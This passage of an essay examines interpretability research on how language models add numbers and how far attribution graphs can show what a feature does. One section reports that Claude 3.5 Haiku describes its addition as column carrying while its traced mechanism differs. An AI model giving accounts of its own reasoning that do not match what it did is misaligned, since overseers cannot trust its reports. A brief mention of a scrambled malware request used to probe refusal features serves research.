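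### Why an estimate and a last digit are enough

The exact path leaves candidates that are ten apart, such as 85, 95 and 105. If the model picks the one closest to its estimate, it will pick 95 whenever the estimate lies between 90 and 100. In general, if the true sum is s and the estimate is wrong by e, then

answer = s + 10 × round(e / 10).

An error of less than 5 in the estimate doesn't change the answer, but a larger one makes it wrong by a multiple of ten. If the exact path failed instead, the answer would be close to the right one but have the wrong last digit.

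| What goes wrong | Answer to 36 + 59 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The rough path gives 87 | 85 | −10 |
| The rough path gives 102 | 105 | +10 |
| The exact path gives a last digit of 4 | 94 | −1 |
| Someone adding in columns forgets to carry | 85 | −10 |

An answer that is ten too low could come from a forgotten carry as well as from a bad estimate. But someone can forget a carry only when the last digits add up to ten or more, whereas an estimate can be too low or too high on any sum.

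### What the errors look like

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, provide data that test this prediction in another model. They gave the same range of sums to GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights, and it got 19.5% of them wrong. More than half of the wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

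Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that GPT-J was forgetting to carry, but the sums on which it was ten too low were not significantly more likely than others to need a carry. That counts against forgotten carries as the main cause and is what one would expect from a poor estimate. They think the errors arise because GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. A slight preference for smaller numbers would explain why the model is more often too low than too high. This is much the same failure as a poor estimate, since the model gets the last digit right but the size of the number wrong.

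With longer numbers, the estimate seems to concern the carry instead of the total. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so at each digit it needs to know the carry from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet. They define a quantity called the carry potential,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

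where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the one after that, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, then, Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1, which gives 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds down. If so, it should make most of its mistakes where Φ is close to a whole number, and those mistakes should leave a digit off by one. They found this pattern, and they also found that the model's activations change gradually as Φ rises, even while the correct carry stays the same.

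Larger models seem to make more mistakes on digits that add up to 9 or 10 than on digits that add up to 5 or 14, which an exact carrying procedure would not do. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on sums of two long numbers and identified two common mistakes. In a close carry error, the model carries when the digits add up to 9 or fails to carry when they add up to 10. In a misalignment error, it shifts one of the numbers sideways. Together, these made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These combined figures don't show how common close carry errors alone are. The pattern of close carry errors was largely consistent with each close carry going wrong independently with probability p, so that the chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ.

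These results suggest that several models combine exact information about digits with an approximate quantity. They don't show that the models all use Haiku's method, because a poor estimate of the total and a poor estimate of the carry produce errors on different sums.

### A bag of heuristics

The idea that models add by combining partial clues is older than the Haiku study. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to recover most of the model's arithmetic performance.

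Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the result has a particular remainder after division by some number. The answer depends on their combined effect. For 226 − 68, many of them each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

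An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A match required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fit the heuristic, so some matches are loose. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. On problems that the heuristic covers, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell by less on other problems. The partial drop makes sense if the remaining heuristics still support the correct answer.

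"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" concludes that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. It describes the heuristics themselves as memorised and treats each neuron as a key paired with a value, as Geva and colleagues had done. This resembles lookup with unusually broad entries. One neuron covers all pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ by between 150 and 180, of which there are more than 25,000.

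The heuristics also don't seem to be a temporary stage that a better method later replaces, as memorisation was in the small model that learned to add modulo 113. Nikankin and colleagues studied copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training and found that the heuristics developed gradually. The heuristics already explained most of the performance of the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

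### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a process that sounds much more like an algorithm. Two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, are among the four that Nikankin and colleagues studied, so the choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement.

They started with how the models represent a single number. Its representation changes steadily as the number grows, but it also has parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They describe it as

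h(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ,

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100].

The list B(a) has nine entries, which the matrix C converts into a pattern of activity in the model. Each cosine and sine pair places the number a on a circle, and increasing a by T moves it once around that circle. Together with the term that grows steadily with a, this gives a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and then inserted a pattern for the original number into the model. Inserting the real activations for the original number raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. The helix pattern raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect.

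One proposal is that the model adds by rotation. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is 36°, so 36 sits at 216°, the position of 6, and 59 sits at 324°, the position of 9. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°. The number at 180° is 5, so the last digit of the sum is 5.

On the circle with period 100, each step is only 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95. This circle could give the whole answer by itself, but an error of more than 1.8° would lead to the wrong number. If the model uses it only to choose between 85, 95 and 105, this circle's angle can be off by up to 18°. The circle with period 10 can also be off by up to 18° before the last digit changes, so using both allows ten times as much noise. The steadily growing part can then separate 95 from 195, which has the same position on both circles.

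So the small circle serves the same function as Haiku's exact path, and the large one serves the same function as its rough path. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because they tolerate noise. To check this, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 and computed sums by adding positions on the line. The line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but this method got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

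The weak point is the rotation itself. A model could rotate with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

but this requires multiplying quantities that come from the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that MLPs in the middle of GPT-J turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and that later MLPs read the answer from it. They could not isolate how the middle layers do this. The helix for the sum also explains less in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think probably uses a modified method.

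### A separate circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues argue in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) that models add units, tens and hundreds with separate groups of neurons. This is surprising in a model like Llama 3 8B, which reads and writes "347" as a single token. For each position in the answer, the researchers selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the possible pairs of digits. They then copied one group's activity from one sum into another.

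For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons are separate from the tens and hundreds neurons, copying their activity from the second sum into the first should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, copying a group's activity changed the answer exactly as intended in 51% of sums for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in Llama 3 70B. The groups are also large. On average, about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belong to at least one group, so the groups are much less specific than a feature in an attribution graph.

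All of those sums avoided carrying. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units activity from a sum with a carry, such as 347 + 415 = 762, into 347 + 231 = 578. The model mostly moved towards answers like 572, with the new last digit and the old tens digit, and much less towards 582, which would include the carry. Like Haiku's exact path, the units neurons therefore seem to produce a digit without passing on a carry.

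The result fits less well with the rest of Haiku's method. If Llama chose the number with the right last digit that was closest to an estimate of 578, it should answer 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. For random digits, that rule would select the answer with the carry about as often as the one without. Llama's strong tendency toward answers like 572 suggests that something in it represents the tens digit, or a range such as 570 to 579, more precisely than a rough total would.

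Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. For instance, they found that the units group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999. This was a small exploratory check, but it shows how the same neuron can be described as either a heuristic or part of a digit circuit.

### Whether rotation and lookup are rivals

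Rotation and lookup might also describe one mechanism at different levels. A feature that reads the circles with period 10 could have the activity

max(0, cos 36°(a − 6) + cos 36°(b − 9) − 1.9).

The threshold of 1.9 is invented, but the formula has the ordinary form of weighted inputs followed by a threshold. If a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, the cosines add up to 2 and the feature is active. If either digit is off by one, they add up to 1.81 and the feature is inactive. For whole numbers, this is a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". If its output points to 180° on the circle for the sum, and 99 similar features cover the other pairs of digits, then the network uses a lookup to rotate one number by the other.

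Kantamneni and Tegmark's analysis of neurons in GPT-J is consistent with this. They modelled the input to each important neuron as a combination of steady and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. A neuron that reads from a helix can look like a heuristic in an operand plot, because the plot shows only when the neuron is active.

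One could try to distinguish the two accounts with an artificial number halfway between 6 and 7, at 234° on the small circle. If the model rotates, adding 9 will give 198°, halfway between 5 and 6. A table could give the same answer without an entry for this number. With the threshold above, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 9 would both be weakly active, and the average of their outputs would also point to 198°. Only a table with narrower entries would return nothing. A table with overlapping entries can handle an input that was never stored, so it no longer fits the strict definition of lookup.

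Even so, neither description amounts to a general method for adding. The circles repeat after 100, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at that point, so neither explains how a model could add arbitrarily long numbers. In that respect, Haiku's method is more like the pair of tables for last digits and estimates than Levesque's short book of instructions.

The neat features may also come partly from the transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by working with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the same 10,000 sums and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then scored each neuron on how well its contributions separated, for example, sums ending in 1 from all the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score near 0 or 1 means almost perfect separation.

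Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron with a score of 0.9 or more for each of the ten last digits, and the best one for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. Plots of these neurons' contributions show the same clean diagonals as Haiku's "sum ends in 5" feature. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may track the approximate size of the sum. They also found one neuron that distinguishes odd from even sums and one for multiples of 5, but none for remainders after dividing by 3 or 7. The periods they found, 2, 5 and 10, are the ones one would expect from the helix.

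This is good evidence that an unmodified model has features for the exact last digit, and weaker evidence that it has a path for the approximate sum. But the evidence covers properties of the sum, not the step that combines two digits into one. That step includes the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features and the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

### How Haiku describes its method

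Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku what 36 + 59 is, and then how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same kinds of input, lookup and sum features as before. The graph has no step that carries a 1 to the next column.

Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights made its answers more accurate. This process doesn't force the explanation to match the mechanism. One exchange can't show how often they differ, but it does show that Haiku's description of its method is poor evidence about whether it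 inferred or looked up the answer.

The mismatch matters more to some theories of concepts than to others. For Brandom, someone who claims that 36 + 59 is 95 must be able to defend the claim, and Haiku's reply is a good defence because its steps are correct and lead to 95. A defence doesn't have to describe how the speaker arrived at the claim, just as a mathematician's published proof doesn't have to show how she found the theorem. Kambhampati's condition that a reasoner must be able to establish the answer from first principles also concerns what the model can do when challenged. Haiku's reply partly meets this condition, though a model could recite the steps for one sum without being able to use them on another.

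Boghossian's account is harder to satisfy, because it depends on the premises that actually led to the conclusion. Haiku's reply gives 6 + 9 = 15 and a carried 1 as its premises, but these don't appear to have produced 95. At best, the model inferred 95 from the sum being near 92 and ending in 5, and nothing in the reply indicates that the model takes those facts to support the answer. On Peacocke's account, by contrast, some transitions need no further reason, so the step from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" could be part of grasping addition even if Haiku can't report making it.

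Haiku's description of its method is wrong about a single forward pass, but it might be right about a longer calculation in text. If someone asked Haiku to show its working before giving the answer, it could write down the 15 and the carried 1 and use them in later passes. The school method would then be part of how it reached 95.

The part of Haiku's method that looks most like lookup is similar to what people do. As Lindsey and colleagues remark, many people have also memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. But someone working on paper then carries the 1, whereas Haiku combines the last digit with an estimate.

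A person adding 36 and 59 in her head might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, then write out the column method when a teacher asks her to explain. The teacher would probably accept that as a reason for the answer, even though it isn't how she got there. She could probably tell him about using 60 if he asked for her real method, but if he asked how she knows that 6 and 9 make 15, she might only be able to say that she remembers it.

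## Whether the same addition features serve other tasks

The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active on prompts like "calc: 36+59=", but Lindsey and colleagues found that it also activates on ordinary text with no plus sign, so it is not just an entry in a table for written sums. In these passages, there was often a reason to expect a number ending in 5, because a number ending in 6 had to be added to one ending in 9.

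One passage is a table of astronomical measurements. Each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. Another is a business table in which costs rise by about $9,000 a row. The last cost was $26,880 and the next is $35,820, so in thousands the sum is roughly 26 + 9 = 35. Lindsey and colleagues observed the feature in these two tables without intervening on it, but they did intervene on it in an academic citation.

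### A citation that needs a sum

The citation gives the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837 and the first digit of the year. Haiku completes the year as 1995. If a journal publishes one volume a year, the year of any volume is

year = (founding year − 1) + volume = 1959 + 36 = 1995.

Neither 1959 nor 1960 appears in the citation. In the attribution graph, features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0 combine with five features that are also active in plain sums, including "6 plus 9" and "near 36 plus near 60". So the model seems to recall a fact about the journal, much as it recalls which state Dallas is in, and then add a number from the text.

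Haiku might also have memorised that volume 36 came out in 1995. The interventions tested how far the answer depends on the addition feature, with these results:

| Change to the model | Most likely years |
|---|---|
| None | 1995 (98.6%) |
| "6 plus 9" suppressed | 1997 (54.8%), 1993 (22.2%), 1998 (8.5%) |
| "6 plus 9" replaced by "9 plus 9" | 1998 (66.6%), 1995 (18.2%), 1997 (7.2%) |

Suppressing the feature leaves the model with roughly the right period but the wrong last digit, as it did in 36 + 59. Replacing it produces 1998, the year volume 39 would have (1959 + 39). A stored link between volume 36 and 1995 can't explain that result, though it might be part of why 1995 keeps 18% of the probability. The feature therefore has the same function in the citation as in the sum, which would not be the case if the two tasks used separate tables.

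### What tells the model to add

The citation contains no instruction to add. The model has to recognise that a sum is needed, and which two numbers to add, before it can use the "6 plus 9" feature. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Haiku does this across such different texts.

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this question for simple word problems. It compares problems that differ in a word like "buys", which calls for addition, or "eats", which calls for subtraction. In Llama-3 8B, the operation reaches the last token at about layers 13 and 14, the numbers reach it at layers 15 and 16, and the model computes the result from layer 18.

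They then took a problem about x and y whose answer was x − y, and copied its activations from the middle layers into a problem whose answer was 5 + 3. The model's preference moved from 8 to 2. The first problem contained no numbers, so the copied activations can't have contained the answer. They supplied the operation, which the model applied to the numbers it already had. Copying activations from multiplication and division problems into addition problems also worked. This is a limited example of the free recombination that Evans required of concepts, and it's hard to explain with a table of complete problems. But a verb like "buys" is a fairly plain cue to the operation, and a citation contains no similar cue.

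### Nine as a step and nine as an answer

In the examples so far, the model outputs the sum. To complete the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it has to get 9 without writing it. Haiku correctly continues with 27.

In the graph for this prompt, the "4 plus 5" features have two effects. They directly raise the probability of "9", which is wrong here. They also activate features that use 9 as an input, and these feed a lookup feature for 3 times 9 that promotes "27". Lindsey and colleagues found another group of features that is active on expressions where a sum is about to be multiplied. This group strengthens both lookups and activates a feature that seems to represent 9 as an intermediate result.

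Here the same 9 could be the answer or a step towards it, depending on the rest of the expression. A model that had only associated "4 + 5" with "9" would answer 9 even when the expression required another step.

It is less clear that this differs from the Texas step. Haiku doesn't write "Texas" either, because the features for "capital" determine what happens next. Side by side, the two cases are

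Austin = capital(state(Dallas))

27 = times(3, plus(4, 5)).

A lookup table can have two keys, so addition can be a lookup even though it takes two inputs and finding a city's state takes one. The only part of the arithmetic case without an obvious counterpart in the Dallas case is the feature for 9 as an intermediate result, which represents what the number is for as well as its value. This resembles the distinction philosophers draw between a content and the attitude someone takes to it. The feature's strongest negative effect on the output is to suppress "9", as it should if 9 is only an intermediate result, but the effect is weak, and most of the suppression comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that it matters much in the real model. They call the graph suggestive, and on this evidence the model computes (4 + 5) * 3 by a chain of lookups of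 about the same kind as the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

Intermediate results also appear in a smaller model. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B expressions with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 + 3 * 3. They converted the activity at each layer into word scores, as if it were the last layer. In 63.6% of the expressions that the model got right, the intermediate result (9 in this example) had the highest score somewhere in the later layers. This shows that the intermediate result was present in those layers, but not that the model used it to compute the answer, 11.

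### A sum on the way to a month

Calendar questions give much better evidence that a model can use a sum without outputting it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and only in later layers turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and so could find the answer by moving six places round from August.

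Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving results between tasks. When they copied the activity for the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and the copied activity never made it more likely to name a month. Activity copied from two questions whose answer was March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers. So the activity at that point represented the sum, not yet the month.

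The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. With one exception, the neurons that matter most for months, weekdays and hours all belong to this set of 28.

The sharing ends after the addition. For "twenty months after October", the model gives the wrong month. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the activity from questions it had got wrong into plain sums, the model gave the correct total (30 for this example) 63% of the time. So the model can often add correctly but then fail to convert the total into a month. They don't explain how it makes that conversion, but it could well use a table from numbers to months with few entries above 24.

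Converting 14 to February is much like going from Texas to Austin, but the addition before it is harder to match with a step in the Dallas example. In the Dallas swaps, researchers put a different place into the same sentence, whereas here a result from one task works in another, and the same few neurons produce it in both.

### Symbols, word problems and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic in different formats. They wrote the same calculations as bare expressions, word problems and Python code, and for each format ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much they affected the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less as more neurons were included, so the most important neurons are the ones the formats share.

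Two experiments, mainly on Llama-3-8B, tested the shared neurons. The first replaced the activity of all the other neurons in the later layers with averages. The model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction, provided that the shared neurons came from the top 100 to 500 in each layer. The second replaced only the shared neurons, and performance collapsed, whereas replacing a random set of the same size had little effect. All the attention heads and the earlier layers worked normally in both experiments, so the shared neurons are enough to finish a calculation once the rest of the model has processed the problem and passed on the numbers.

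Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair the model's mistakes. They took calculations that the model got right in code or as a word problem but wrong as a bare expression, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. In division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, while copying from code gave more variable results. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures. They conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit for each format.

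The repair is limited evidence that the formats share the addition itself. The successful run had the same numbers and had already reached the answer, so the copied activity may have contained it. Naganna and colleagues also labeled the neurons by the kind of rule each one follows. For addition written in symbols, rules about the result outnumber rules about the two inputs by more than three to one. The formats may therefore mostly share the last stage, in which the model selects a number to write, since all three end in a numeral. Of the shared addition neurons, 54% got the same labels in every format, as did about 20–25% of the shared neurons for the other operations. These rates are far above chance, but a neuron may still do somewhat different work in different formats.

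In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared the circuits that five models use for "2 * 1 + 3" and for "two times one plus three", where the answer is also a word. The circuits were similar. The circuit was different when the models only had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating it. So the circuitry shared across formats depends on having to calculate, not on the presence of digits.

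The sharing has limits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models addition and subtraction problems with two- and three-digit numbers, first in numerals and then in words. For each model, they found the 1% of MLP units that mattered most in each format, then measured the overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

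| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 between sets of equal size means that English shares about a quarter of its units with numerals. This is well above the 1% expected by chance, but too little to suggest a single adder for every format. Kisako and colleagues may have found more similarity because they compared connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, and two formats can use the same layer but different neurons within it.

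The overlap also helps predict whether a model answers correctly. A model almost always got a problem written in words wrong when it hardly used its numeral circuit, and was more likely to be right, though it still often failed, when it did use the circuit. We would expect this if the model has one circuit that adds well but sometimes fails to pass it number words such as "quarantaquattro". De Varda and colleagues don't claim this much, because their method shows which units a model uses but not what those units compute.

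### Adding the values of variables

In a large model, it is hard to know which combinations the training text contained. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, avoided the problem by training a two-layer transformer on nothing but sequences like

c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?

The answer here is 36. Totals wrap around at 59, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the pairs from training, in every form. Removing 1 + 3, for example, also meant removing c + 3 with c = 1. The model still got 99.4% of the removed pairs right. They also kept some variables out of certain positions in the sum during training, and the model got 99.6% of those cases right when later tested on them.

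The second layer's attention retrieves the number assigned to each variable and passes it to the MLP, which does the adding. The MLP receives almost the same input for b + 4, where b is 3, as for 3 + 4. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this part of the network and gave it the numbers directly, it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. So the model has one adder, which works the same way whether a number was written in the sum or fetched from earlier in the sequence.

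For part of training, the model failed whenever b was the second item in the sum. The adder was already working, but attention wasn't retrieving the value of b, and the errors disappeared once it did. As with the months, the weak point was a connection to the adder.

This is the clearest case of recombination, but the model is tiny and had only one thing to learn. It generalised to all pairs only if training included at least a quarter of them, and to sums of two variables only if these were at least a fifth as common as plain sums. Without examples of the combination, it didn't learn to add and to fetch values separately and then combine the two.

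### Whether a shared table is still a table

The obvious reductive reply is that finding the same table used in several tasks is no evidence against lookup. The entry that maps 6 and 9 to 5, the last digit of their sum, is the same whether the numbers come from an addition problem or a citation. A system built from lookups should share its tables, because sharing saves space, as chaining does.

That seems right as far as the table goes, but the reply leaves out the steps that must come before the table can be used. The founding date of *Polymer*, the month of August and the variable b all have to become numbers in a form the adder accepts, and something has to select addition as the operation. One can call each conversion a lookup as well. August to 8 is surely a stored association, and so is *Polymer* to 1960. But the value of b exists only in the sequence the model is reading, so no stored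 entry can supply it. The model must have learned how to find a value, whatever the value is.

The sceptic's account now resembles Levesque's short book, which needs instructions as well as tables. The models' instructions differ from those of someone who has mastered addition. A person who can add 44 and 22 and knows the Italian words for them can add "quarantaquattro" and "ventidue", but most of the models that de Varda and colleagues tested usually can't.

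The comparison with Texas is also a little unfair. Lindsey and colleagues followed the "6 plus 9" feature through several kinds of text but examined the Texas features' effects in only one sentence, about a capital. Those features might be just as active in other contexts. If suppressing them also impaired Haiku's answers about Texan courts and rivers, the recalled fact would serve many tasks too. But as far as anyone has shown, it still wouldn't combine with a second quantity to produce a result that neither determines alone.

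## Whether attribution graphs can establish what role a feature plays

Researchers traced the "6 plus 9" feature more widely than the Texas features, so some of the contrast between them may reflect how they were studied rather than how the model works. Both the richer reading and the lookup reading rely on attribution graphs, which describe a replacement model that imitates Haiku imperfectly.

### What a graph leaves out

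Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, each of which shows that a mechanism operates on some prompt but not how common it is. They succeeded on only about a quarter of their prompts, and they call their published examples a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools.

This selection is a bigger problem for the lookup view than for the inference view. A satisfying graph of one couplet is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, though not that it usually does. But the claim that every case breaks down into retrieval and lookup has to hold for all prompts, including the three quarters for which nobody has a satisfying graph.

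Error nodes are gaps in a graph that can completely hide a feature's causes and so make its role harder to establish. When Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

Holding attention fixed can hide the main step. In another test, the prompt asked when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens around that option, but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. With that step missing, the computation looked like a simple lookup of a letter. The extension by Kamath and colleagues should help in cases like this.

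Finally, a graph normally contains only active features, which is a serious gap for diagnosis. If Haiku ruled out a disease by suppressing the features that represent it, the disease would be missing from the graph, just as it would be if nothing had activated those features. Anthropic's researchers met this problem when they studied why Haiku answers questions about famous people but declines questions about unfamiliar people. They compared prompts about real and invented people and found that features for a famous name suppress the features for declining. Comparing prompts about patients who differ in one finding might similarly reveal diseases that the model has ruled out.

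### Paths that the model may not contain

A graph can also get the route wrong while predicting the right output, as happened in the toy model from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. In simplified form, the difference is

real circuit: A → B → C

transcoder's version: A → B and A → C.

In both versions, C follows whenever A is present. But in the real circuit B causes C, whereas in the transcoder's version B is a side effect that causes nothing further, so B has a different inferential role in each. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can favour this rewrite, presumably because one feature that writes to several layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

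This distortion makes a model look shallower than it is, which favours the sceptic. A middle step that still appears in the graph, as Texas does, is therefore more credible. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that a graph can also contain an indirect path that Haiku doesn't have.

Interventions can catch either error, but only if researchers measure the effect after the layers where they intervene. To change a feature, they choose a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at values computed in advance, so direct effects on other features within the range match the graph almost automatically. In later layers, the model can depart from the graph's prediction. Mechanisms that the graph missed may outweigh the direct effect, or an indirect path in the graph may not exist in the model.

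Changes in the model's output are the strongest evidence because the output comes after all of this. They are also easy to interpret, since nobody needs to label the word "Sacramento".

Anthropic's own tests suggest how far to trust the rest of a graph. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers disturbed the real model and the replacement model in the same way, the two models' responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The responses then diverged further with each layer. A short path in a graph is therefore better supported than a long one, unless researchers have tested the long one separately.

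The strength of the interventions is another problem, since some of the Dallas swaps needed eight times the features' original strength. Anthropic's researchers also typically tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect. The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to how much a feature matters in a normal run, and a strong enough intervention might produce behaviour that never occurs naturally. But it is much less likely to produce "Constantinople" by accident, so the objection weakens as the predicted output becomes more specific.

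### Features that respond to a cue

An attribution graph's feature labels may be wrong even where its arrows are right. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that one might label "reasoning", taken from sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between text with written-out reasoning and ordinary web text.

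They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as three single words or a short phrase, into the web text. If the feature tracked reasoning, this should have had little effect. Instead, it significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Counting only large effects, conventionally shifts of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range was 23% to 66%.

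Ma and colleagues also tested 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote passages that contained no reasoning but activated each feature, and reworded passages of reasoning until the feature barely activated. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", whatever came next.

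They offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that the model's activity on a passage of reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in such passages, such as the word "wait". The rest, g, varies from one passage to the next and is spread over k − 1 other directions. An idealised sparse code shrinks the activity along each direction by λ/2, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and sets anything smaller than that to zero. On average, the squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

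b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4, and the varied part is spread over 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared length. For the varied part, u is 2, so it keeps at most about 5%. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a tool could find features that reliably mark reasoning text without capturing the reasoning itself.

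These results don't carry over directly to the Haiku graphs. "Reasoning" is a much vaguer label than "rabbit", and Lindsey and colleagues looked for features that influenced a particular answer, not features that distinguished two kinds of text. The Haiku features also can't be responding to the words "Texas", "rabbit" and "preeclampsia" themselves, since none of them appears in the prompts. But the preeclampsia features might still become active whenever a text mentions pregnancy and blood pressure together, even if it describes a healthy patient. Researchers could test this by adapting Ma and colleagues' method to put the same medical words into a report of a routine check-up.

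The same study also shows why a drop in a model's performance is weak evidence about a feature's role. Ma and colleagues added single features to one model at twice their maximum activity, and one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. That drop could occur whether or not the feature has the role attributed to it, because pushing a model hard in almost any direction may make it worse at difficult questions.

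### Why a role needs several labels

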